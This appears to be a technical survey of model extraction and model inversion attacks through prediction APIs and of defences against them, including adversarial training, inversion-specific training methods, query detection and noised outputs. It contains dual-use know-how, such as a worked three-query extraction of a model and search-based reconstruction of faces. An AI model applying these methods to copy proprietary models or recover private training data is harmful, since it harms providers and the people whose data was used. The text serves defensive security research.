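# Adversarial training and query detection as defences against model inversion and extraction through prediction APIs

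## What a prediction API reveals and where a defender can act

A prediction API is an online service that runs a machine-learning model on an input, such as a photograph or a row of customer data, and returns the output. The customer never receives the model itself. Security researchers call this black-box access. With white-box access, the customer would also have the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Companies sell black-box access because a good model is expensive to train and the training data may be private, as with medical records, survey answers or pictures of faces.

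Even with black-box access, customers can collect information about the model, because each answer carries a little and they can keep the answers. Two attacks exploit this. In model extraction, an attacker uses the answers to build a substitute model that behaves like the provider's model, called the target model. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs recognisable information about the training data, such as the face of someone whose photographs the provider trained on. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) distinguishes the two by direction, with extraction going from model to model and inversion from model to data.

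Adversarial training changes how the provider trains the model, while query detection looks for suspicious patterns in customers' queries. Other defences alter the model's answers or help the provider show later that a suspect model is a copy of its own. Judging any of these defences requires knowing roughly what the attacks need.

### What comes back with each answer

A classifier that sorts images into ten classes can return just the winning label or add confidence scores, the probabilities it gives to the classes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) orders the possible outputs from least to most detailed: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, all the scores, and the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model computes before converting them to probabilities. An attacker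 generally does better with each increase in detail.

Commercial services have tended to return fairly detailed outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported that cloud services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores. *Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defence for such services, describes a similar situation a decade later, with specialised classifiers that return scores and language models that expose log-probabilities for their top few candidate outputs. Honest customers want these numbers. A clinic, for example, would like to know whether a diagnosis came with 51% or 99% confidence, so a provider that returns only labels makes its product worse.

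A language model mainly returns text, which is enough to train another model on. Doing this against the provider's terms is called unauthorised distillation.

### Copying a model with three queries

The simplest extraction needs only school algebra. Logistic regression is a model that gives the probability of "yes" from a weighted sum of the inputs. With two inputs it has three unknowns, the weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b:

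p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Turning this round gives the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b exactly. So each returned probability is a linear equation in the unknowns. Suppose an attacker sends three inputs:

- (0, 0) returns 0.5. The log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so b = 0.
- (1, 0) returns 0.731. The log-odds are ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, so w₁ = 1.
- (0, 1) returns 0.119. The log-odds are ln(0.119/0.881) = −2, so w₂ = −2.

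The attacker now has the whole model. For the input (1, 1), which the attacker never sent, the substitute computes log-odds of −1 and a probability of 0.269, which the target would also return.

With d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries recover them as long as none of the queries is redundant. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a range of public data sets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Their copies gave the same label as the target on every input tested. At Google's prices the theft would have cost less than ten cents. The cost does not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

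This is a particular problem for query detection, because the attacker can choose all 41 queries in advance and send them as one batch. A detector that needs a few hundred queries to classify an account could not flag the attacker until after the model had been copied.

Withholding the scores makes extraction harder but does not prevent it. In the example, a label shows only which side of the line x₁ = 2x₂ an input falls on, and the weights 2 and −4 would produce the same labels as 1 and −2. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies from labels alone that matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space, but for neural networks and regressions with several classes they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores.

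### Why deep networks cost more and yield only a likeness

Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of non-linear operations, so no formula solves the equations that link their parameters to their outputs. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters. They fitted the parameters by gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step and may stop at a good but inexact solution. With 1,112 queries, the copy gave the target's label on 98.17% of test inputs. With 11,125 queries, about five per parameter, it did so on 99.96%. At that rate, copying a network with hundreds of millions of parameters would take a billion or more queries.

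Some networks can be recovered exactly. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks directly, given logits at 64-bit precision. They also proved that exact recovery can, in the worst case, take a number of queries exponential in the network's width, because a network can confine some of its behaviour to a very small region of the input space.

Against deep networks, then, attackers usually give up on the parameters and train a substitute on the question-and-answer pairs. The standard measure of success is agreement, which much of the literature calls fidelity. It is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same label. In the notation of Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, for a substitute s, a target t and n reference inputs:

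agreement = (1/n) · Σ 𝟙[s(xᵢ) = t(xᵢ)]

where 𝟙 is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. Agreement differs from accuracy, which compares the substitute with the true labels. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy and would be happy to lose the target's mistakes. A thief who wants to rehearse an attack on the target needs those mistakes too.

Jagielski and colleagues measured agreement on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, against a target with 95.75% accuracy:

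| Queries | Agreement, training on the answers alone | Agreement, training also on unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

The right-hand column comes from semi-supervised learning, in which the substitute also learns from images that the attacker never sent to the API. The setup is generous to the attacker, who had all 50,000 of the target's training images and lacked only the labels. Still, 250 queries with these extra images beat 4,000 without them. A provider therefore can't name a number of queries below which its model is safe, because that number depends on what data the attacker already has.

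There also seems to be a limit to how closely an extracted model can match its target. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues repeated one extraction with different random seeds and got 93.4% agreement on test images. Matching the target's seeds raised this only to 93.7%. On random noise, agreement was around 60%. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites the 93.4% as the maximum reached even by an attacker with the full training data. That is right for this experiment but shouldn't be treated as a general limit. The Fashion-MNIST target was only about 90% accurate, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Jagielski and colleagues reached 97.6% agreement.

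The answers to an attacker's queries only partly determine the target model, because many different models fit the same answers. Baltz and colleagues extracted models trained on census data, then made 5,000 slight variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. On an income prediction task, even with very few units off, at least one variant contradicted the original copy on 8 to 10% of people. Between 20% and 74% of people got a different label from at least one variant, though this range is less alarming than it looks because 5,000 variants have 5,000 chances to differ. An attacker whose copy has 95% agreement with the target may therefore not have the same product, and a defence that lowers agreement by a few points may not have removed anything the attacker wanted.

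A larger query budget does not always produce a better copy of a language model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) scores copied models on capability, resemblance to the target and quality of output, and varies the query budget for four attacks. In two of them, the copies lost capability as the budget grew. In the other two, the copies kept their capability but resembled the target much less at 10,000 queries.

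### Where extraction queries come from

A detector has to infer the purpose of queries from the queries themselves, so their origin matters more to a defender than the attacker's training method. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three sources of queries.

**Natural data.** The attacker queries the API with ordinary photographs or texts collected from public sources. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) studied attackers who know nothing about the target's training data. Random images from a quite different distribution still produced a good copy, and the paper reports a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. Each query is a normal picture, but a defender might detect the attack because many of the queries are out-of-distribution. These are inputs unlike the data that the model was trained on or normally receives, such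 as pictures of kitchens and bicycles sent to a bird classifier.

**Small modifications of seed inputs.** The attacker starts with a few genuine inputs and sends many slightly altered versions of them to learn where the target's label changes, so the queries arrive as families of near-duplicates. The technique is closely related to the adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model this way and used it to make adversarial examples that also fooled the target. As *D-ADD* (2025) points out, such copies classify much less accurately than those from other attacks, because the attacker wants to trace the target's boundaries, not replace it.

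**Fully synthetic inputs.** An attacker with no data can train a generator, a second network that invents inputs. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's output shifts with small changes in the input. *CaBaGe* (2024) explains that an early version of the attack estimated this with a great many extra queries, and *QUEEN* (2024) calls the required query budget enormous.

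A detector tuned to one source of queries can miss queries from another. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of earlier detectors, one handles modified seeds but neither natural nor synthetic queries, and another handles only natural data.

### Inversion as a search

Extraction spreads its queries over the input space, while inversion directs them at one target. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) introduced the form of inversion that later work builds on. The attacker knows a person's name and can query a face-recognition model that has that name as a class. The attack starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name. In symbols, it looks for the input x that maximises fᵢ(x), the score for class i.

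The attack was tested on models trained on photographs of 40 people. Paid online workers saw a reconstructed face and had to pick that person out of five photographs or say that the person was absent. For the simplest model, the workers were right about 75% of the time overall, and the most skilled came close to 95%. More complex models gave blurrier faces, which workers identified less accurately.

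Those reconstructions used white-box access. Through an API, the attacker has to estimate each pixel's effect by querying, which Fredrikson and colleagues put at about 2d queries per step for an image of d pixels. Their images had 10,304 pixels, so one step takes roughly 20,600 queries. Tramèr and colleagues give the same figure for reconstructing a whole face, which is probably too low because the white-box search on that model averaged between five and six steps. Fredrikson and colleagues expected a single black-box run on the more complex models to last 50 to 80 days.

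Tramèr and colleagues also found that inversion takes far fewer queries if the attacker extracts the model first. Reconstructing all 40 faces through the API would take some 800,000 queries, while extracting the model took 41,216. They could then run the inversion on their own computer, and the results looked no different from those on the real model. A provider that blocks inversion searches but not extraction has therefore not protected its training data.

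Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, notes that earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks had failed to produce convincing results, and presents an attack that uses a generator. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic face, so the attacker searches over z instead of over thousands of separate pixels. Shou (2025), in *PPO-MI*, writes the black-box version as a search for the z that maximises P(y | T(G(z))), the probability that the target model T gives to person y. The paper lists budgets of 20,000 to 100,000 queries for attacks of this type, though it gives inconsistent figures for its own attack. These attacks are harder to detect because every query is a plausible face. The main remaining sign of an attack is a long sequence of faces drifting towards one identity.

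The usual measure of success is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier assigns to the right person. The classifier should be independent because the attack searches for images that raise the target model's own score, so a high score from the target is weak evidence of success. Shou reports 79.7% on a data set of celebrity faces but does not say which classifier assigned the images to the intended person. Even when attack accuracy is high, the attacker obtains a representative image of the class rather than an actual photograph.

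### Three places to intervene

A provider can act when it trains the model, when a query arrives and when it returns an answer.

Training happens before any customer uses the model, so the protection and drawbacks of any measure the provider takes at this stage apply equally to all customers. Adversarial training, one such measure, trains the model on worst-case small changes to its inputs so that it still classifies them correctly. It is meant to defeat adversarial examples and does not guarantee that the model will be harder to copy or invert.

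When a query arrives, the provider can inspect its content and also, as *Caliber* notes, the account, the IP address and the timing. It can judge each query alone or compare it with stored earlier queries, an approach called stateful detection. A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Both rates depend on what counts as a case, such as a query or an account. A detector that flags 1% of benign queries will raise about ten false alarms for an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries, whereas one that flags 1% of honest accounts will raise none for 99 honest customers in 100.

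Researchers disagree on how much detection can achieve. Yao and colleagues argue that extraction queries from all three sources differ measurably from the target's training data. *Caliber* assumes that, in practice, a provider cannot reliably tell extraction from legitimate heavy use, because their volumes and distributions overlap. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since an honest customer with unusual data can also send queries unlike the training data.

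The provider's last opportunity to act is when it responds to a query. It can round the scores, add noise to them, withhold them or refuse to reply. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also lists rate limits and access controls. The provider can apply these measures to every customer or only to accounts that a detector has flagged. Yao and colleagues object that altering scores makes the service less useful and offers no protection where the API returns only labels.

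## Adversarial training and other training-time defences against inversion

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool, but it probably also makes the training data less secure, because models that resist adversarial examples tend to reveal more about the data they were trained on. Most of the training methods that reduce inversion also leave the model easier to fool.

### One step of adversarial training

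Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce the loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the right label y a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst slightly changed version of each input x. In the notation of Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, who credit the method to Madry and colleagues, it solves:

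min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training data, and δ is the change to the input, which may alter each value by at most a set limit ε. The inner maximum finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum finds parameters that keep the loss low despite it.

The logistic regression with log-odds x₁ − 2x₂, which three queries were enough to copy, also illustrates one step. Suppose a training example is (1, 0.3), its correct answer is "yes" and ε is 0.1.

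1. On the unchanged input the log-odds are 0.4, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.599 and the loss is 0.51.
2. The worst change lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1. At (0.9, 0.4) the log-odds are only 0.1, the probability is 0.525 and the loss is 0.64.
3. The trainer keeps the label "yes" and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss at (0.9, 0.4). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.04 and −1.98 and the bias becomes 0.05, which raises the probability there to 0.548.

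No formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so the trainer has to search for it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that increases the loss, pulls any value that has gone past ε back to the limit, and repeats. Torp and colleagues say ten repeats is typical. Each repeat needs a pass through the network, so a training step takes about eleven passes instead of one.

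### Why a robust model is easier to invert

In a linear model, the worst change lowers the log-odds by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, that is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which matches the drop from 0.4 to 0.1. A photograph has many thousands of values, and a model can learn thousands of faint patterns that each move the score slightly. These patterns are useful because they also hold for new photographs. But a change too small for a person to notice can reverse many of them at once, so researchers call them non-robust features. Adversarial training penalises a model for relying on them, so the model relies more on features that a tiny change can't erase, such as the shape of a jaw.

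An inversion attack searches for an input that the model scores highly as a chosen person. Against an ordinary model, the quickest way to raise that score is to combine many faint regularities, so the search ends at a meaningless pattern that the model labels with great confidence. Adversarial training removes many of these shortcuts, so the search has to produce something that looks like the person to get a high score.

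Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, gave an early demonstration on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained one network design both conventionally and adversarially, trained a second design only conventionally, and ran three white-box attacks. The simplest attack started with a grey image and changed it to raise the score for a class such as "bird". The conventional version of the first network labelled the image a bird after 3 steps, while the adversarially trained version took 1,136. By the end, the conventional network gave its image a bird score of 150, compared with an average of 11 for real training images. That image was full of repeating fragments, while the image from the adversarially trained network showed one recognisable bird.

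A second attack, which builds an image from coarse to fine, improved the results on the conventional networks but made little difference on the robust one. Mejia and colleagues report results for the third attack, which uses a generator, only on conventional networks, so the comparison between the two kinds of training rests on the first two attacks. The generator could get the desired output from those networks with slight noise, and its pictures mostly reflected the attacker's own images.

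The reconstructions revealed features that the pictures in a class had in common. Reconstructed planes had blue sky around them and boats had water, while dogs, which appear in many settings, had plain, contrasting backgrounds. Advertisements on trucks came out as blurred lines. Some reconstructions seemed closer to particular training pictures. For example, the training pictures most similar to the bird reconstructed from the robust network had the same blue neck and black body.

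Mejia and colleagues' results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the risk. They judged the images mostly by eye, and a recognisable image of a bird doesn't breach anyone's privacy. The average distance to the nearest training picture fell from 97.1 to 82.4 with adversarial training, but they used each target network to select its own "nearest" picture. The robust network had also fitted its training data more closely, which could explain some of the extra exposure. Its accuracy was 99.7% on training pictures and 78.5% on new ones, against 95.7% and 84.9% for its conventional counterpart.

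### Five defences designed for inversion

Other training methods do target inversion. MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are meant to limit the private information in the model. NegLS and Trap-MID disturb the gradients that a white-box attacker uses to work out how to change an image to raise its score.

- **MID** (mutual information defence) penalises the model during training for how much its internal features reveal about the input. It also adds random noise when the model answers a query, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *From Head to Tail* (2025).
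- **BiDO** (bilateral dependency optimisation) penalises statistical dependence between the inputs and the internal features, using a measure called HSIC. A second term rewards dependence between the features and the correct labels, to keep the model accurate.
- **TL-DMI** (transfer learning defence against model inversion) takes a network already trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private ones. The aim is to have fewer parameters that encode private information.
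- **NegLS** (negative label smoothing) trains the model to be consistently overconfident. An attacker who follows the scores uphill then gets little guidance about which way to go.
- **Trap-MID** builds in a trapdoor, a trigger pattern that makes the model return a particular label. The attacker's search tends to find the trigger instead of the face.

Torp and colleagues tested all five on ResNet-152, a large image network, trained on the FaceScrub photographs of 530 celebrities. The white-box attack used a generator of realistic faces. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs that the model labels correctly.

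| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 12.2% | 89.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 0.6% | 77.0% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 12.1% | 84.7% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NegLS | 90.6% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 76.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MID lowers clean accuracy slightly, and TL-DMI and NegLS lower it by about five points, but the loss can be much larger. On CelebA, with 1,000 celebrities, TL-DMI cut clean accuracy from 83.8% to 68.8%. Training one more layer on the private images brought clean accuracy back to 81.4% but raised attack accuracy from 8.0% to 28.1%. MID barely protected CelebA, with an attack accuracy of 47.4% against 49.7% for the undefended network.

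The values of ε in the table are much smaller than the usual test value of 0.031, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. At 0.031, every network in the table, including the undefended one, scored zero. Torp and colleagues saw differences only when they reduced ε to fractions of a single step.

### Whether limiting information is what protects

The MID, BiDO and TL-DMI papers explain their results in much the same way: the less a model depends on its training images, the less an attacker can recover. Torp and colleagues dispute this with three experiments, some more convincing than others.

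The first measures HSIC, the dependence that BiDO is supposed to reduce. At the first of four points inside the network, HSIC was 71.7 without a defence and 73.7 with BiDO, so BiDO had not reduced it. Torp and colleagues then found settings that reduced HSIC to 2.2 at that point and to low values at the next two. With these settings, attack accuracy was 81.5%, slightly worse than with the standard ones. HSIC is only one way to estimate dependence, but this is strong evidence against the BiDO paper's explanation of how the defence works.

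In the second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training photographs and trained a network until it had memorised 99.6% of them. The attack failed completely. This is not very surprising, because after shuffling each label covers a random mixture of people, so there is no single face to reconstruct.

The third experiment removed 97.8% of the pixels from every photograph before training. The resulting network still had 91.0% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 59.2% of its reconstructions. The attack's success rate was 63.4% against an undefended network of similar accuracy whose training had been stopped early, so removing nearly all the pixels barely improved privacy. The remaining 2.2% is about 1,100 pixels per photograph, which is enough for a crude picture of a face, and the attacker's generator can fill in the rest.

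Torp and colleagues think the defences work by moving the model towards non-robust features. To test this, they fitted an equation that predicts attack accuracy A from clean accuracy C and from robust accuracy R at three sizes of change:

A = β₀ + β₁C + β₂R(0.0025) + β₃R(0.0005) + β₄R(0.00001)

Across undefended networks and those with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, the version of the equation suited to percentages accounted for about 95% of the variation in attack accuracy (R² ≈ 0.95). Once the equation included robust accuracy, adding clean accuracy explained almost no further variation. The pattern did not hold for the defences that disturb gradients.

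The R² of 0.95 is less impressive because the fit has five coefficients and only 18 networks. MID also complicates the finding, because on CelebA its ResNet-152 network had higher robust accuracy than the undefended one at ε = 0.0025 (13.9% against 5.0%). At ε = 0.00001 its robust accuracy was much lower (57.4% against 81.8%), but some of that gap is probably an artefact. Robust accuracy here counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The MID network was right about 72% of the time under each attack alone, but only 57.4% of the time under all four. For the other defences, the combined figure is practically the same as the figure for the strongest single attack. Random noise in MID's outputs would produce this pattern, since each attack gives the noise another chance to cause a mistake.

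### Anti-adversarial training

A correlation can't show that non-robust features cause the privacy, so Torp and colleagues also ran adversarial training in reverse. Their anti-adversarial training solves:

min_θ E [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min_δ L(θ, x + δ, y′) ], with y′ ≠ y

In each step, the trainer takes a photograph of one person, picks another person y′ at random, and computes a slight change to the photograph that pushes the model's prediction towards y′. The trainer then rewards the model for labelling the original photograph correctly and for labelling the changed one as y′. The changed photograph still looks like the first person to a human, so the second reward teaches the model to rely on the invisible pattern instead of the visible face. The number λ sets the weight of the second reward.

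Torp and colleagues trained ten networks on FaceScrub and randomly assigned five of them to the reversed procedure. The procedure cut attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%. Because the added term was the only deliberate difference, the experiment is much stronger evidence of causation than the regression is.

Their main network kept 93.9% clean accuracy, 1.9 points below the undefended one, with an attack accuracy of 5.8%. However, it lost nearly all of its remaining robustness. Robust accuracy fell from 89.9% to zero at ε = 0.0005, and from 96.0% to 11.9% even at ε = 0.00001, a change of a few thousandths of one brightness step.

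How much this loss of robustness matters to a provider depends on how robust the model was before. Undefended networks already fail at the usual test size. API customers also lack the gradients that the strongest attacks use. Square, one of the four attacks tested, needs only queries. Against it, the undefended network still labelled 89.4% of images correctly at ε = 0.0025, and the anti-adversarial network only 10.1%. At ε = 0.031 the figures were 0.2% and 3.8%. So a provider loses resistance to very small changes, but had hardly any to larger ones. The loss matters more for a face-recognition system that controls a door, because its owner would want more robustness than an undefended network has, and this method trains the network in the opposite direction.

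The method is also less adjustable than one would expect from the formula. Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.15 lowered clean accuracy from 93.9% to 89.9% without improving privacy (attack accuracy was 7.1%). Training often became unstable in later rounds, so Torp and colleagues saved the network at points where its accuracy was still high.

### How the defences fare against an adapted attack

All these figures depend on one attack with fixed settings. A defence that disrupts that attack will look private even if the model still contains the private information. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested for this with 13 training conditions: no defence, the five defences above, three further inversion defences, anti-adversarial training, adversarial training at two strengths, and MixUp, which trains on blends of pairs of photographs.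 They used two network designs and two sets of faces, which gave 52 models, and ran the standard attack and two adapted versions of it on each.

Smith and colleagues also trained a second evaluator adversarially, because the usual one is a conventionally trained classifier and may itself respond to patterns that people can't see. Both evaluators scored the same images. These are the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. A few figures differ from those of the earlier study because Smith and colleagues retrained some of the networks and targeted 100 people instead of all 530.

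| Training | Clean accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Anti-adversarial | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
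| Adversarial, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

NegLS loses the most protection when the attack is adapted. It looks like one of the best defences against the standard attack, but an adapted one raises attack accuracy from 10.5% to 69.2%. Its developers had tried changing the attack, but they made the relevant changes one at a time and missed the effect of combining them. When Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients of the NegLS network, they could make out eyes, a nose and a mouth even though the standard attack was failing, which suggested that the network still held the facial information.

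An adapted attack should be compared with the same attack on an undefended network, which succeeded 96.9% of the time. By that measure, Trap-MID lowers the success rate by about 10 points, NegLS by 28, MID by 38 and TL-DMI by 51. These reductions are real but much smaller than the developers' tests suggest.

NegLS does not collapse in every setting either. On CelebA, attack accuracy against it rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while accuracy against the undefended network rose from 45.9% to 69.5%. Smith and colleagues also applied their changes to a second inversion attack on FaceScrub, where they improved the attack in three of the 13 conditions. One of these was NegLS, where attack accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Anti-adversarial training resisted the adapted attacks in almost every test, but nobody had designed the adaptations to target it, and a more specific attack might do better.

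### How much adversarial training leaks depends on the judge

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict Mejia and colleagues. Both adversarially trained networks leak less than the undefended one when measured with the usual evaluator, but more when measured with the robust one. For the stronger version of adversarial training, the same reconstructions score 43.0% with one evaluator and 90.1% with the other.

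Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as the truth, and the new one may give higher scores to images from networks trained the way it was. On FaceScrub it halves the undefended network's score, which is consistent with that bias. But on CelebA it scores the undefended network slightly higher than the usual evaluator does, 51.8% against 45.9%, and still puts the two adversarially trained networks well ahead, at 71.3% and 73.4%, so the bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A third measure uses a separate face-recognition network to calculate the distance between the reconstruction and real photographs. By this measure, the weaker adversarial training brought reconstructions closer to the real person than the undefended network did, while the stronger version left them further away.

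Human judges, such as the paid workers in Fredrikson and colleagues' test, could settle this, but the study used none. On balance, the evidence suggests that adversarial training increases exposure, though by how much is uncertain. The mechanism implies an increase, the reconstructions in the 2019 study looked more recognisable, and the effect is large when measured by the evaluator that relies more on visible features. The benefit to the provider is also modest for faces. The stronger FaceScrub network, trained against changes of 0.031, classified only 12.8% of images correctly under changes of that size.

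Smith and colleagues then fitted the equation linking robustness and leakage to 16 networks that were undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and used it to predict leakage for 32 networks trained in other ways. R² on the new networks was 0.60 with the standard attack and evaluator, and 0.74 with the adapted attacks and the robust evaluator. The typical error fell from 28 percentage points to 16. The link therefore extends to defences that Torp and colleagues had expected to be exceptions, including those that disturb gradients.

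With an error of 16 points, robust accuracy is still a rough guide. The individual coefficients are less reliable than the overall fit. In the first study, clean accuracy had almost no effect and robustness to the smallest changes went with more leakage. In the second, clean accuracy had a large positive coefficient and robustness to the smallest changes had a negative one. The predictors overlap so much that their separate effects can't be identified from the data. Torp and colleagues' estimates of how much robustness is lost for each point of privacy gained, from 0.31 to 5.4 points depending on ε, therefore deserve little weight.

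Smith and colleagues offer a geometric reason for the link. An attack that uses a generator can only move between images the generator can produce, so it can't follow a gradient that points towards invisible noise. The gradients of robust models point more towards changes in visible features, so the attack can use more of them. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't yet confirm it. A direct measure of this gradient alignment predicted leakage poorly, with an R² of 0.09 on the new networks.

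### What carries over to a prediction API

Both of these studies assume white-box access. An attacker with the parameters can do everything an API customer can, so a model that withstands strong white-box attacks should also be hard to invert through an API. However, a model that fails against white-box attacks may still be safe behind an API.

Li and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained MobileNetV2 and Swin Transformer with four of the defences on VGGFace2, a face dataset covering thousands of people, and tried to reconstruct 49 of them using one white-box and three black-box attacks. Their own black-box attack trains a substitute model on 2,500 answers from the target model, then uses about 1,000 queries per person, compared with 80,000 for an earlier attack.

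| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Range of the three black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDO | MobileNetV2 | 92.2% | 94% | 8–22% |
| BiDO | Swin | 91.6% | 55% | 6–22% |
| MID | MobileNetV2 | 91.3% | 94% | 6–14% |
| MID | Swin | 89.5% | 84% | 4–18% |
| NegLS | MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 88% | 4–31% |
| NegLS | Swin | 92.5% | 65% | 8–24% |
| TL-DMI | MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 82% | 6–20% |
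| TL-DMI | Swin | 92.0% | 35% | 2–10% |

The table has no row for an undefended MobileNetV2 or Swin network. The nearest comparison is with two undefended networks of other designs trained on the same collection, where the white-box attack reached 94% to 100% and the black-box attacks 24% to 50%. Against that rough baseline, BiDO and MID barely weakened the white-box attack on MobileNetV2 but cut the success of the black-box attacks by half or more. On Swin, BiDO weakened both kinds. Li and colleagues conclude that defences affect black-box attacks much more than white-box ones, and the results mostly support this. But with only 49 people, each person accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

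The protection also depends on the attacker's generator. When Li and colleagues switched to one trained on more varied faces, the black-box attacks' scores against the MID version of MobileNetV2 rose to between 16% and 41%. Some black-box scores may be too high, because Li and colleagues noticed that the 80,000-query attack sometimes produced badly distorted faces that the evaluator still identified with confidence. The robust evaluator was meant to expose this same weakness in automatic judges.

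MID hinders black-box attacks more than white-box ones because a black-box search compares the scores of slightly different images, and random noise in the answers obscures the differences. Li and colleagues found the disruption so severe that they dropped the live search against MID and used only what they could reconstruct from the substitute. The robustness tests of Torp and colleagues appear to show the same effect. Under the query-only Square attack at ε = 0.031, the MID network on FaceScrub still labelled 88.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.2% for the undefended network. Yet the white-box attack on MID's MobileNetV2 network recovered 46 of the 49 people. MID seems to protect an API much as adding noise to the returned scores would, by obstructing the search while leaving the information in the model.

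Disturbing gradients should help less against attackers who don't use the target's gradients. The table gives slight support for this, as NegLS has the highest black-box figure for each network, but a difference of one to four people out of 49 is too small to rely on.

None of these four studies runs a black-box inversion attack on an adversarially trained model, so the size of the added risk for an API provider is still an inference from white-box results. The studies also do not test black-box inversion of Trap-MID or anti-adversarial networks. Li and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the defences it faced, which matters because adaptation undid much of the apparent protection in the white-box tests. The experiments also do not measure whether an extracted copy of a robust model, inverted as Tramèr and colleagues inverted theirs, reveals as much as the original.

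## Altering answers and detecting searches to stop inversion

A provider can obscure a model's answers, as MID does, without retraining the model. This is useful because retraining a large, established classifier for privacy is impractical, as *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) notes that methods that obscure answers mainly address attackers with restricted access. Someone who holds the parameters can compute the original scores.

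Much of this work concerns an attack in which the attacker trains a second network, called an inversion model, instead of searching for a face. The inversion model reconstructs a photograph from the confidence scores the target model gave it. To train it, the attacker sends public photographs to the API and trains the network to rebuild each one from its scores. The network can then rebuild pictures from other people's scores, such as those in a leaked log. Researchers usually measure reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt picture, so a higher error means better protection.

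### Noise that misleads the inversion model

Wen, Yiu and Hui (2021), in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples*, turn the idea of an adversarial example against the attacker. The provider slightly changes the scores so that the inversion model rebuilds the wrong picture. If y is the list of scores for photograph x, e is the noise, A is an inversion model and R is the reconstruction error, the provider solves:

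max_e R(x, A(y + e)), with ‖e‖ ≤ ε and the same top label as before

The altered scores must also remain valid probabilities. The provider doesn't have the attacker's inversion model, so it trains its own on public data and relies on the same noise working against both models. It makes ten small changes to the logits, each in the direction that most increases its own model's error. If another label overtakes the original one, the provider corrects this by raising the original label's logit.

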